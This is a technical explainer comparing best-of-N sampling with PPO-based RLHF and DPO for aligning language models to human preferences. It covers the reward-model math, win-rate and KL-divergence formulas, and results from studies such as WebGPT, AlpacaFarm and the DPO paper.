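# Best-of-N sampling as a baseline against PPO-based RLHF and DPO

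## How best-of-N, PPO and DPO use preference data

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's answers without training it further. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. It is also called best-of-n, best-of-K, reranking or rejection sampling. It is one of several techniques for fitting language models to human preferences. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its standard form adjusts the model's weights with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, also adjusts the weights, but without reinforcement learning.

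Training with PPO or DPO takes work and computing power, so researchers often compare the results with best-of-N to see what the training gained. Studies have used best-of-N as a method competing with PPO, as a substitute for PPO, and as a nearly optimal curve showing how much improvement a method can get for a given amount of change to the model.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

All three methods can start from the same data: a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person preferred. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, collected these comparisons for summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the model they were training, and human evaluators picked the better of two.

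The starting point is usually an SFT model, which has already had supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It normally also serves as the reference policy, the model that best-of-N samples from and that trained models should not stray too far from. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model seen as a probability distribution over answers.

Best-of-N and PPO both need a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

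$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ is the other. This loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answers well above the rejected ones. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

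### Three ways to use the pairs

Best-of-N puts the reward model to work at the moment of answering:

1. Draw N answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from the reference policy.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score, $\hat{y} = \arg\max_i r(x, y_i)$.

Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, unlike a training method also called rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune the model on the top-scoring answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats the two as closely related methods that share the generating and scoring steps.

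PPO uses the same reward model as a training signal. It searches for a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, measured by the KL divergence (defined below), and the constant $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores are less reliable outside that range. In each round of PPO, the current policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers somewhat more likely while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. A learned value function estimates expected reward to stabilize these updates.

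DPO gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the objective above, whose exact solution was already known:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy, in other words, takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies them by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. The trouble lies in $Z(x)$, a normalizing constant that sums over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and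 the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO uses the same loss as the reward model, but replaces the score with how much more likely the policy is to produce an answer than the reference model is. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs the model still ranks incorrectly.

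PPO and DPO do their extra computation once, during training, and then generate a single answer per query. PPO needs more training compute than DPO because the policy has to keep generating new answers as it learns, while DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. Best-of-N skips this training but needs extra compute for every query. For example, a service that answers a million questions with best-of-16 has to generate and score sixteen million answers. When preferences change, best-of-N needs only a new reward model, whereas PPO and DPO have to train the language model again. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) stresses this advantage because training the language model is the most compute-intensive part.

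### Win rate, KL divergence and overoptimization

Comparing the methods requires measures of both benefit and change. The usual measure of benefit is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a method's answer to a comparison answer, with a tie counting as half a win. The judge may be a person, another language model or a reward model. The comparison answer may come from the reference policy, a human writer or a strong outside model. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing both the judge and the source of the comparison answers.

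The measure of change is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero means that the two distributions are identical. For example, if a procedure keeps sampling from the reference policy until it gets an answer in the top tenth by reward, every answer it can return is ten times as likely as under the reference policy, so its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. Researchers generally want a small KL divergence for a given gain, because they reason that a model close to the reference has kept most of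 the reference's other abilities.

The reward model's score is a proxy for a target such as human judgment, which the literature calls the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that as a method pushes the proxy score higher, the gold reward first rises and then falls. They call this decline overoptimization, and it occurs with both best-of-N and PPO.

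### What picking the best of N does to the distribution

Researchers can find best-of-N's win rate and KL divergence with a short calculation, whereas with PPO and DPO they have to train a model first.

Replace each answer's score by its quantile $u$, the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower. An answer with $u = 0.9$ beats 90% of what the reference policy would write. If no two draws ever tie, the quantile of a random answer from the reference policy is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt and whatever scale the reward model uses. The best of N answers is then the largest of N such evenly spread numbers. It falls below a given value $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$, and differentiating gives the density

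$$p_N(u) = N u^{N-1}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution this way, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the density form. Since the reference policy has density 1 at every quantile, best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile $u$ by the density $N u^{N-1}$. With N = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely, and an answer at the median becomes half as likely.

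The win rate over the reference policy, with the reward model itself as judge, is now the average of $u$, because $u$ is by definition the chance of beating a fresh reference answer:

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\, du = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

The same result can be derived without calculus. If we draw N + 1 answers from the reference policy, use N of them for best-of-N and keep the other as the opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the best. The opponent therefore wins one time in N + 1.

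The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor $N u^{N-1}$. The average of $\log u$ under best-of-N is $-1/N$, and so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

| N | Win rate over the reference policy, judged by the reward model | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 |
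| 128 | 99% | 3.86 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few answers. Going from one answer to four adds 30 percentage points, while going from 16 to 128 adds about five and takes eight times as much computing. The KL divergence also grows slowly, with the logarithm of N. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that reaching 10 nats would take an N of around 60,000. OpenAI's researchers had typically been able to reach that divergence with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

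Both formulas assume no ties, but a model can write the same answer twice, which creates a tie even if every distinct answer has its own score. Beirami and colleagues proved that, once ties are possible, both formulas are only upper bounds. Their simplest case is a model with two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-4 returns the good answer with probability 15/16. From the definitions, the win rate is 72% and the KL divergence is 0.46 nats, whereas the formulas give 80% and 0.64 nats. As N grows, the true KL divergence levels off at log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without bound.

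For long answers the error is usually negligible, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", they found it loose even at N of about 20. A chart that uses the formula to place best-of-N puts it too far from the reference policy, which makes it look slightly worse than it is.

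There is a much larger gap between the win rates in the table and those a human judge would report, because the table's win rates use the same scores to pick the answer and to grade it. A reward model that scored answers at random would produce the same table, though people would see no improvement. The formula therefore can't show whether the reward model is any good. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a study of a question-answering system with a web browser, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, against the 98% in the table. Ordinary disagreement between people and the reward model could explain the drop. If, as a rough simplification, a person agreed with the reward model on 70% of pairs, however far apart the scores were, the human win rate of best-of-64 would be about 69%, and no increase in N could lift it above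 70%.

### Why best-of-N makes a useful baseline

PPO has many settings, including the learning rate, the penalty $\beta$ and the length of training, and a poor result may only mean that someone chose them badly. Best-of-N carries much less of this risk because it has only two settings, N and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, and changing them requires no retraining. Nakano and colleagues listed this difference among the possible reasons why best-of-N beat PPO in their experiments, writing that "RL requires hyperparameter tuning, whereas rejection sampling does not," although they did tune the temperature with human evaluations. The choice of N also matters. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N achieves an optimal win rate under mild conditions, but only with a well-chosen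 N, because a very large N favors answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Rescaling the reward model's scores does not affect best-of-N, which uses only their order, whereas in PPO's objective doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

Best-of-N is also useful because it tests the reward model separately from the training algorithm. If PPO performs poorly, the cause may be the reward model's scores or the optimization, and the PPO result alone cannot show which. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from the same SFT model, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with how well its chosen answers scored on those tasks. When they trained the SFT model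 by PPO with each of 17 reward models, the link was much weaker. Reward models of quite different accuracy led to similar results, and some of the most accurate ones did badly because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained. Best-of-N could show that those reward models picked good answers, and therefore that the problem arose in using them for PPO.

However, the test covers a limited range. Best-of-16 moves less than 2 nats from the reference policy, so the reward model scores the sort of answers that the reference policy already writes. PPO can move several times as far, and a reward model that ranks ordinary answers well may still give high scores to the strange ones that PPO finds.

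## Best-of-N as a rival to PPO: WebGPT and AlpacaFarm

Best-of-N and PPO can use the same reward model, so researchers can compare them directly by asking people which method's answers are better. Two early studies did this and got opposite results. Nakano and colleagues found that best-of-N beat PPO in the WebGPT experiments, while Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that PPO beat best-of-N, though by a margin close to the noise. Both studies used models that are long out of date, so the win rates are mostly of historical interest, but the causes of the disagreement still affect comparisons.

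### WebGPT: sampling ahead of PPO

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that ran searches, opened pages, quoted passages and then wrote a paragraph-length answer with references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. Nakano and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 recordings of people doing this task, a step they call behavior cloning. The behavior-cloned model is the experiment's SFT model. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between answers.

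Both methods started from the behavior-cloned model, and best-of-N chose from 4, 16 or 64 answers. The 68% win rate reported earlier for best-of-64 is for the 175-billion-parameter model, the largest. At that size, people preferred the PPO model's answer to a behavior-cloned answer only 58% of the time. The paper does not report a direct comparison of the two methods, but under the Bradley–Terry model these rates imply that best-of-64 would beat PPO about 61% of the time.

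Nakano and colleagues suggested four possible reasons:

1. Sixty-four attempts use more computing power per question than one, and this may help by itself.
2. The web is unpredictable. With many attempts the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model can judge what it found with hindsight.
3. The comparisons behind the reward model came mostly from behavior-cloned and best-of-N answers, so its scores may have been more reliable for sampling than for PPO.
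4. PPO needs more tuning, as discussed above.

*WebGPT* did not test these explanations separately. The second applies mainly to tasks like browsing, where one bad search can spoil an attempt. The third is a problem with the data more than with PPO, and developers can reduce it by collecting comparisons on the PPO model's own answers, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did.

PPO and best-of-N work at different stages, so one can combine them by drawing N answers from the PPO model and picking the best. This added little to best-of-N alone, and the final WebGPT systems left PPO out. One likely cause is that both methods optimize the same imperfect score. Another is that PPO lowers the policy's entropy, which makes its answers less varied. If a model writes nearly the same answer 64 times, picking the best one gains almost nothing. Nakano and colleagues proposed changing the PPO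 objective to train models to do well under best-of-N, and several groups have since developed such methods. For instance, one of the baselines in *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) samples a group of answers and rewards only the best.

The starting model also needs careful tuning. In early runs, PPO had a larger lead over behavior cloning, but much of it disappeared once the researchers tuned the behavior-cloned model's number of training epochs and sampling temperature. Researchers who skip this step can credit PPO with gains that tuning would have produced with less compute.

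### AlpacaFarm: PPO ahead of sampling

Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap way to develop preference-training methods, using language models in place of human annotators. To check that the simulation worked, they ran the main methods with simulated preferences and, separately, with human ones.

AlpacaFarm fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The resulting SFT model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair for a total of $3,000. Separately, 13 simulated annotators, each a different prompt to GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003 (all OpenAI models), also chose between the answers. The researchers flipped 25% of the simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. PPO training used a further 20,000 instructions.

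For each of the 805 test instructions, a judge compared the method's answer with one from Davinci003. Crowdworkers judged the models trained on human labels, and the simulated pool, this time without random flips, judged those trained on simulated labels.

| Method | Simulated win rate over Davinci003 | Human win rate over Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% ± 1.8 | 55.1% ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 46.8% ± 1.7 | not tested |
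| Best-of-n | 45.0% ± 1.7 | 50.7% ± 1.8 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% ± 1.7 | 45.7% ± 1.7 |
| SFT model | 36.7% ± 1.7 | 44.3% ± 1.7 |

PPO leads best-of-n by 4.4 points in the human evaluation. The reported errors are about the size of one standard error for a win rate near 50% on 805 instructions. If the two errors were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the lead would be 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold of two. Because both methods answered the same instructions, a paired analysis might give a more precise estimate, but errors of this size leave out the variation between PPO training runs. The human data favor PPO but don't rule out a tie. The 1.8-point gap in simulation is well within the noise. The evidence that both methods improve on the SFT model is stronger, with gains in the human evaluation of 10.8 points for PPO and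 6.4 for best-of-n.

The numbers in the two studies are not directly comparable, because WebGPT compared each method with the starting model and AlpacaFarm compared each with Davinci003. A rough conversion using the Bradley–Terry model suggests that, in AlpacaFarm, people would prefer PPO to the SFT model about 61% of the time and best-of-N about 56% of the time. The corresponding WebGPT figures are 58% and 68%. PPO therefore gained about as much in both studies, while best-of-N did far better in WebGPT. WebGPT had a much larger reward model, more comparisons to train it on and a browsing task in which attempts could differ widely. Any of these could explain the difference, but neither study isolates their effects.

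It is also unclear which N AlpacaFarm used in its human evaluation. The results table labels the sampling row "Best-of-1024", the default setting, but elsewhere Dubois and colleagues give a human win rate of 51% for best-of-16, call it the best result apart from PPO, and put the optimal N at around 16. The human win rate of 50.7% therefore probably belongs to best-of-16. The difference matters because N can be too large. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that on grade-school mathematics problems, the reward model's score rises with N while accuracy peaks and then falls. If PPO was compared with best-of-1024, it may have beaten a badly tuned baseline.

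Dubois and colleagues write that best-of-n beat every method except PPO, but DPO has a higher simulated win rate than best-of-n. Their statement holds for the human results, which do not include DPO. Since the simulated difference is only 1.8 points, AlpacaFarm's results don't establish which of the two is better.

### How label noise changed the ranking

The random flips in the simulated labels strongly affected how the methods compared. Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single GPT-4 prompt as the only annotator, set to give the same label every time. It was a good annotator by the usual measure, agreeing with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% against 66%). But with this annotator, best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results.

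With labels from people or from the noisy pool, win rates rose at first and then fell as the researchers increased n or trained PPO for longer. With the single GPT-4 annotator, win rates did not fall. The researchers attribute the fall to inconsistent labels, which produce a reward model with more errors, so a search through 1,024 answers is likely to find one that the model overrates. People disagreed with the majority of other annotators 35% of the time and the noisy pool 43%, compared with 10% for GPT-4.

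A further experiment supports this account. The researchers trained reward models on labels with different amounts of random flipping and used each for best-of-n. With no flips, the win rate kept rising with n, even when the labels came from all 13 simulated annotators. Of the rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that made the win rate fall at large n. Random inconsistency, rather than differences between the annotators, therefore caused most of the decline.

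The GPT-4 result is also an unusually easy case for sampling, because GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so the reward model only had to learn one consistent judge's preferences. When people judged instead, PPO trained on the GPT-4 labels won 50% of comparisons with Davinci003, compared with 43% for PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels and 55% for PPO trained on human labels. The GPT-4 labels thus produced a better model than the noisy simulated ones, even though they were a misleading guide to how the methods would rank with human labels.

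### Longer answers and expert iteration

Both methods made the answers much longer. With human feedback, answers averaged 278 characters for the SFT model, 565 for best-of-16 and 683 for PPO after 40 training steps. Crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, so length probably accounts for some of the gains. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model credited the German people in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a full paragraph of history that mentioned "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was in fact chancellor. Dubois and colleagues were unsure whether either method had improved the accuracy of the answers.

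PPO's extra 118 characters may also explain part of its lead over best-of-16, but probably not all of it. Best-of-128 answers averaged 680 characters, almost exactly PPO's length, yet the researchers found that an n of about 16 worked best.

AlpacaFarm also tested whether a model can learn to produce best-of-n answers in a single attempt. In one round of expert iteration, the researchers ran best-of-16 on new instructions and fine-tuned the SFT model on the winning answers. The resulting model scored 3.1 points below best-of-n in simulation and 5.0 points below it in human evaluation. Its human win rate was only 1.4 points above the SFT model's, which is within the error. Fine-tuning on the selected answers thus captured little of the benefit of best-of-n, and Dubois and colleagues took this as a reason that a more complex algorithm such as PPO might be worth using.

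### Sixteen answers against one

One objection to these comparisons is that best-of-N uses more compute at inference than PPO. It generates 16 answers for each one from PPO in AlpacaFarm, and 64 in WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues did find PPO useful when little inference compute was available per question.

PPO needs extra compute only once, during training, and the AlpacaFarm timings allow a rough estimate of when this saves compute overall. On eight A100 GPUs, PPO reached its best performance in less than two hours, while best-of-16 took about four hours to answer 20,000 instructions on the same hardware. PPO training therefore took no more compute than answering about 10,000 instructions with best-of-16. A popular chatbot answers far more than that, but a research project may never need to. The estimate leaves out failed training runs and the search for good PPO settings, which can take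 more compute than the final run. DPO also needed little compute, training in under three hours on half as many GPUs.

The larger the training run, the more questions best-of-N can answer before its extra sampling uses as much compute as the training. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) estimates that the DPO training of Tülu 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. A common rule is that generating a token (a word or part of a word) takes two operations per parameter, so the same compute would generate about 1.1 billion tokens. If answers average 500 tokens, that is enough for the fifteen extra answers of best-of-16 on roughly 150,000 questions, not counting the compute needed to score the answers.

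Developers can also allocate samples more carefully. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) first draws a few answers to each prompt to estimate how the scores vary, then divides the remaining samples among the prompts accordingly. This stayed competitive with dividing 20% more samples equally. The saving is useful but small compared with a sixteenfold difference.

Whether the unequal comparison is fair depends on its purpose. A company choosing a system to run for millions of users should count the cost of every answer. A researcher who wants to know how much a reward model can improve answers has less reason to, and can learn something from best-of-N even when N is impractically large. WebGPT also gave both models the same number of samples by applying best-of-N to the PPO model, and PPO's advantage over the behavior-cloned model mostly disappeared.

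### Comparisons since 2025

More recent studies make similar comparisons, but with important differences. One obstacle is memory. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) points out that PPO has to hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the value function, the reward model and the reference policy. It also raises a fairness problem, since a reward model trained on a larger dataset would strengthen PPO with information that DPO did not have.

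The RewardBench 2 experiments of Malik and colleagues, described earlier, also included DPO. The starting SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. DPO raised this to 60.3, about the same as the best PPO run's 60.7. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks and cannot be ranked against these. Of the 17 reward models used for both best-of-16 and PPO, the one that gave best-of-16 its highest score, 56.4, took PPO only to 54.5, barely above the starting model. The one used in the best PPO run gave best-of-16 a middling 51.5. A comparison that uses a single reward model, as in WebGPT and AlpacaFarm, may therefore favor whichever method that reward model suits better.

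*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet can do worse than a less accurate one when used for RLHF. Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning depends on the size of the differences between scores, so it has little to learn from when good and bad answers score almost the same.

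The closest recent comparison with human judges is for image generation. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares best-of-16 sampling from a text-to-image model with single images from a version of the model trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each sample with others for the same prompt instead of using a value function. A separate vision-language model picked the best of the original model's 16 images. People judged the picked image correct for 70.4% of 398 prompts, against 75.9% for the trained model's single image. A second round of judging gave a similar gap of 6.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from the fifth of the prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On the rest, best-of-16 did about as well as the trained model.

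As in AlpacaFarm, the size of the gap depended on the judge. The trained model led by 10.8 points under an automatic judge similar to the training reward, while best-of-16 led by half a point under one similar to the picker. Compute use also followed the same pattern. Best-of-16 used 16.4 times as much compute per prompt, so the trained model's savings would offset every 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. However, the training reward in this study checked automatically whether an image matched its prompt, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods compare when the reward model predicts people's tastes.

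Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning ability or only makes answers they could already produce more likely. In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that models trained on automatically checked answers win when each model gets one attempt, but that the original models catch up when both get many. Other researchers have found that models can learn to solve new problems with longer training. Bhatnagar found some evidence for both views in image generation. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the original missed in 128 attempts, but the original solved half of those when given 1,024 attempts. These studies use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. This assumes a checker that always recognizes a correct answer, whereas best-of-N has to rely on an imperfect reward model to find it. According to the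 automatic judges in Bhatnagar's study, 16 attempts included a correct image for 75.6% of prompts, but the picker chose a correct one for only 58.8%. A high pass@k therefore does not mean that best-of-N would do equally well on a preference task, where no such checker exists.

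## Best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO in the DPO paper

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they needed to show that it could match PPO without reinforcement learning. They tested it on three tasks and used best-of-N as a baseline in two. In the dialogue task, they had no PPO model worth comparing with, so they used best-of-128 instead.

| Task | Starting model | Measure | PPO | Best-of-N |
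|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | GPT-2 large, fine-tuned on reviews | Classifier's score at each KL divergence | Yes | No |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-J, fine-tuned on human summaries | Win rate over human-written summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Single-turn dialogue | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on preferred answers | Win rate over the dataset's preferred answers | An outside model, which failed | Yes, N = 128 |

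### What each experiment compared

In the sentiment task, the model had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier labeled the training pairs and graded the results, so the gold reward was known exactly. The experiment consisted of 22 training runs across several methods, with different limits on how far the model could move from the reference policy. For PPO, the target KL divergences were 3, 6, 9 and 12. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. The experiment included no best-of-N runs, so it can't show how close either method came to the reward best-of-N would have earned.

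The summarization experiment used Reddit's TL;DR data and the human preferences collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, DPO won about 61% of the time. PPO's best win rate, also at temperature 0, was 57%. Best-of-N's highest win rate, which the paper shows only on a chart, was also below DPO's. PPO was much more sensitive to temperature than DPO, and at high temperatures its win rate could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J.

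A four-point gap is small, and the result depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. Comparing DPO with PPO directly, GPT-4 preferred DPO 47% of the time when asked simply for the better summary, and 54% when told to value concision too. Human judges preferred DPO in 58% of 272 responses. If those responses were independent, the lead would be 2.7 standard errors, but some pairs had several judges, so the true uncertainty is larger. The researchers used the concision prompt for their main results because it matched human judgments more closely overall. DPO also kept its lead on news articles, which neither model had trained on, beating the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

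For dialogue, the researchers used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contains 170,000 conversations that each end in a preferred and a rejected answer. No standard SFT model existed for this data, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers. DPO started from this model, and best-of-N sampled from it. With each method at its best temperature, DPO matched or beat best-of-128, and it was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's preferred answers.

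The researchers chose N = 128 after trying 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 samples on both dialogue and summarization. Performance leveled off at roughly 64 to 128, so stopping at 128 is unlikely to have handicapped best-of-N. But best-of-N's gains shrink as N grows even when the reward model scores the outputs, so the plateau does not show whether PPO could have improved further with the same reward model.

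### The argument for the substitution

The researchers did try a public PPO model trained on the Anthropic data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They then wrote that they considered best-of-128 "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance". The argument has three premises:

1. Best-of-N and PPO optimize the same reward function.
2. The two methods performed similarly on the Reddit summaries.
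3. The similarity carries over to dialogue.

If all three hold, then DPO's good showing against best-of-128 suggests that it would also have kept up with PPO.

Two methods can share a reward function and still perform differently. In the sentiment experiment, DPO and PPO had the same objective, yet DPO did far better. PPO can also move further from the reference policy than best-of-N. Best-of-128 stays within 3.9 nats of it, while the sentiment runs set PPO targets as high as 12 nats. The extra distance could put PPO ahead of best-of-N or lead to overoptimization, and WebGPT and AlpacaFarm reported opposite results on which method did better.

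On summaries, best-of-128 and PPO scored similarly only when each used its own best temperature. At temperature 0, where PPO did best, best-of-N has no effect because all N answers are identical. At high temperatures, PPO performed much worse. Both methods scored below DPO, but that alone doesn't show they perform equally well.

Carrying the result over to dialogue is the weakest step, since the two tasks used different base models, different preference data and different ways of making the starting model. The failed PPO model came from outside the project and, according to its name, has 6 billion parameters, about twice as many as the model the researchers used. It is weak evidence of what PPO could do, because its failure could have come from its training data, reward model or settings. The direct test would have been to run PPO with the same reward model that best-of-128 used.

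There is still a good case for using best-of-128. DPO could easily have beaten the public PPO model, but comparing it with a badly tuned model would have made it look better than it was. Best-of-128 avoids this problem and is a demanding baseline, since it gets 128 attempts at each question and DPO gets one. It is therefore useful to know that DPO matched it, whether or not best-of-128 resembles PPO. However, the dialogue experiment can't show that DPO matches a well-tuned PPO model.

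### DPO against better-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues tested that claim in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They compared the methods on two dialogue datasets with Llama models and two sets of programming problems with CodeLlama models of up to 34 billion parameters. One of the dialogue datasets was the Anthropic data, so they ran the kind of PPO experiment that the DPO paper lacked, though with a larger and newer model.

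PPO scored highest there, averaging 0.718 on a separate reward model used only for evaluation, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for an iterative version of DPO that collects new pairs from the model as it improves. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters. This score allows ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,000 samples, so it already includes a good deal of selection.

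Xu and colleagues traced PPO's success to normalizing the advantages (estimates of how much better an answer is than expected), using large batches, and slowly updating the reference policy toward the trained one. Their claim in the abstract that PPO surpassed the other methods "in all cases" is slightly too strong. The SFT model narrowly beat PPO on the APPS programming problems at 7 billion parameters, and iterative DPO gave less harmful answers than PPO in one of the safety comparisons. The programming results are also weaker evidence about preference learning, because the reward came from running test cases, which are far more reliable than a model of human preferences.

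The study weakens the case for reading the DPO paper as evidence that DPO generally performs as well as PPO. But DPO kept up with PPO in AlpacaFarm's simulation and nearly did in RewardBench 2, so the study doesn't settle the question for every setup. It also doesn't test whether best-of-N can stand in for PPO, because it has no best-of-N baseline that uses a learned reward model.

Part of DPO's disadvantage comes from training on a fixed set of answers. Its loss depends only on the answers in the preference pairs, so the loss can improve while the model gets worse. Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, where C is terrible, and the data contain only a comparison in which A is preferred to B. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, a policy with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 89% has a lower DPO loss than one with 60%, 10% and 30%, because it makes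 A ten times as likely as B instead of six, even though it usually gives C. PPO would generate C during training and, if the reward model gave it a low score, make it less likely. Collecting new pairs from the model as it trains helps DPO in the same way. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which doing this at each iteration gave much stronger results than standard DPO.

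### Why a separate reward model can help

The advantage of fresh answers is puzzling, because the reward model that scores them was trained only on the same preference pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

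To find out why practice differs from theory, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries with the same loss and settings, changing only the data. Offline DPO used the human-labeled pairs. Online DPO drew 25 summaries per post from the model, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same pairs, and used the best and worst as a new pair. In a later version of the paper, with GPT-4o as judge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time with offline DPO and 56.1% with online DPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, the win rates were 54.9% and 60.8%. Because both versions train only on which answer won, the gap can't come from the size of the differences between scores, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found important for reinforcement learning.

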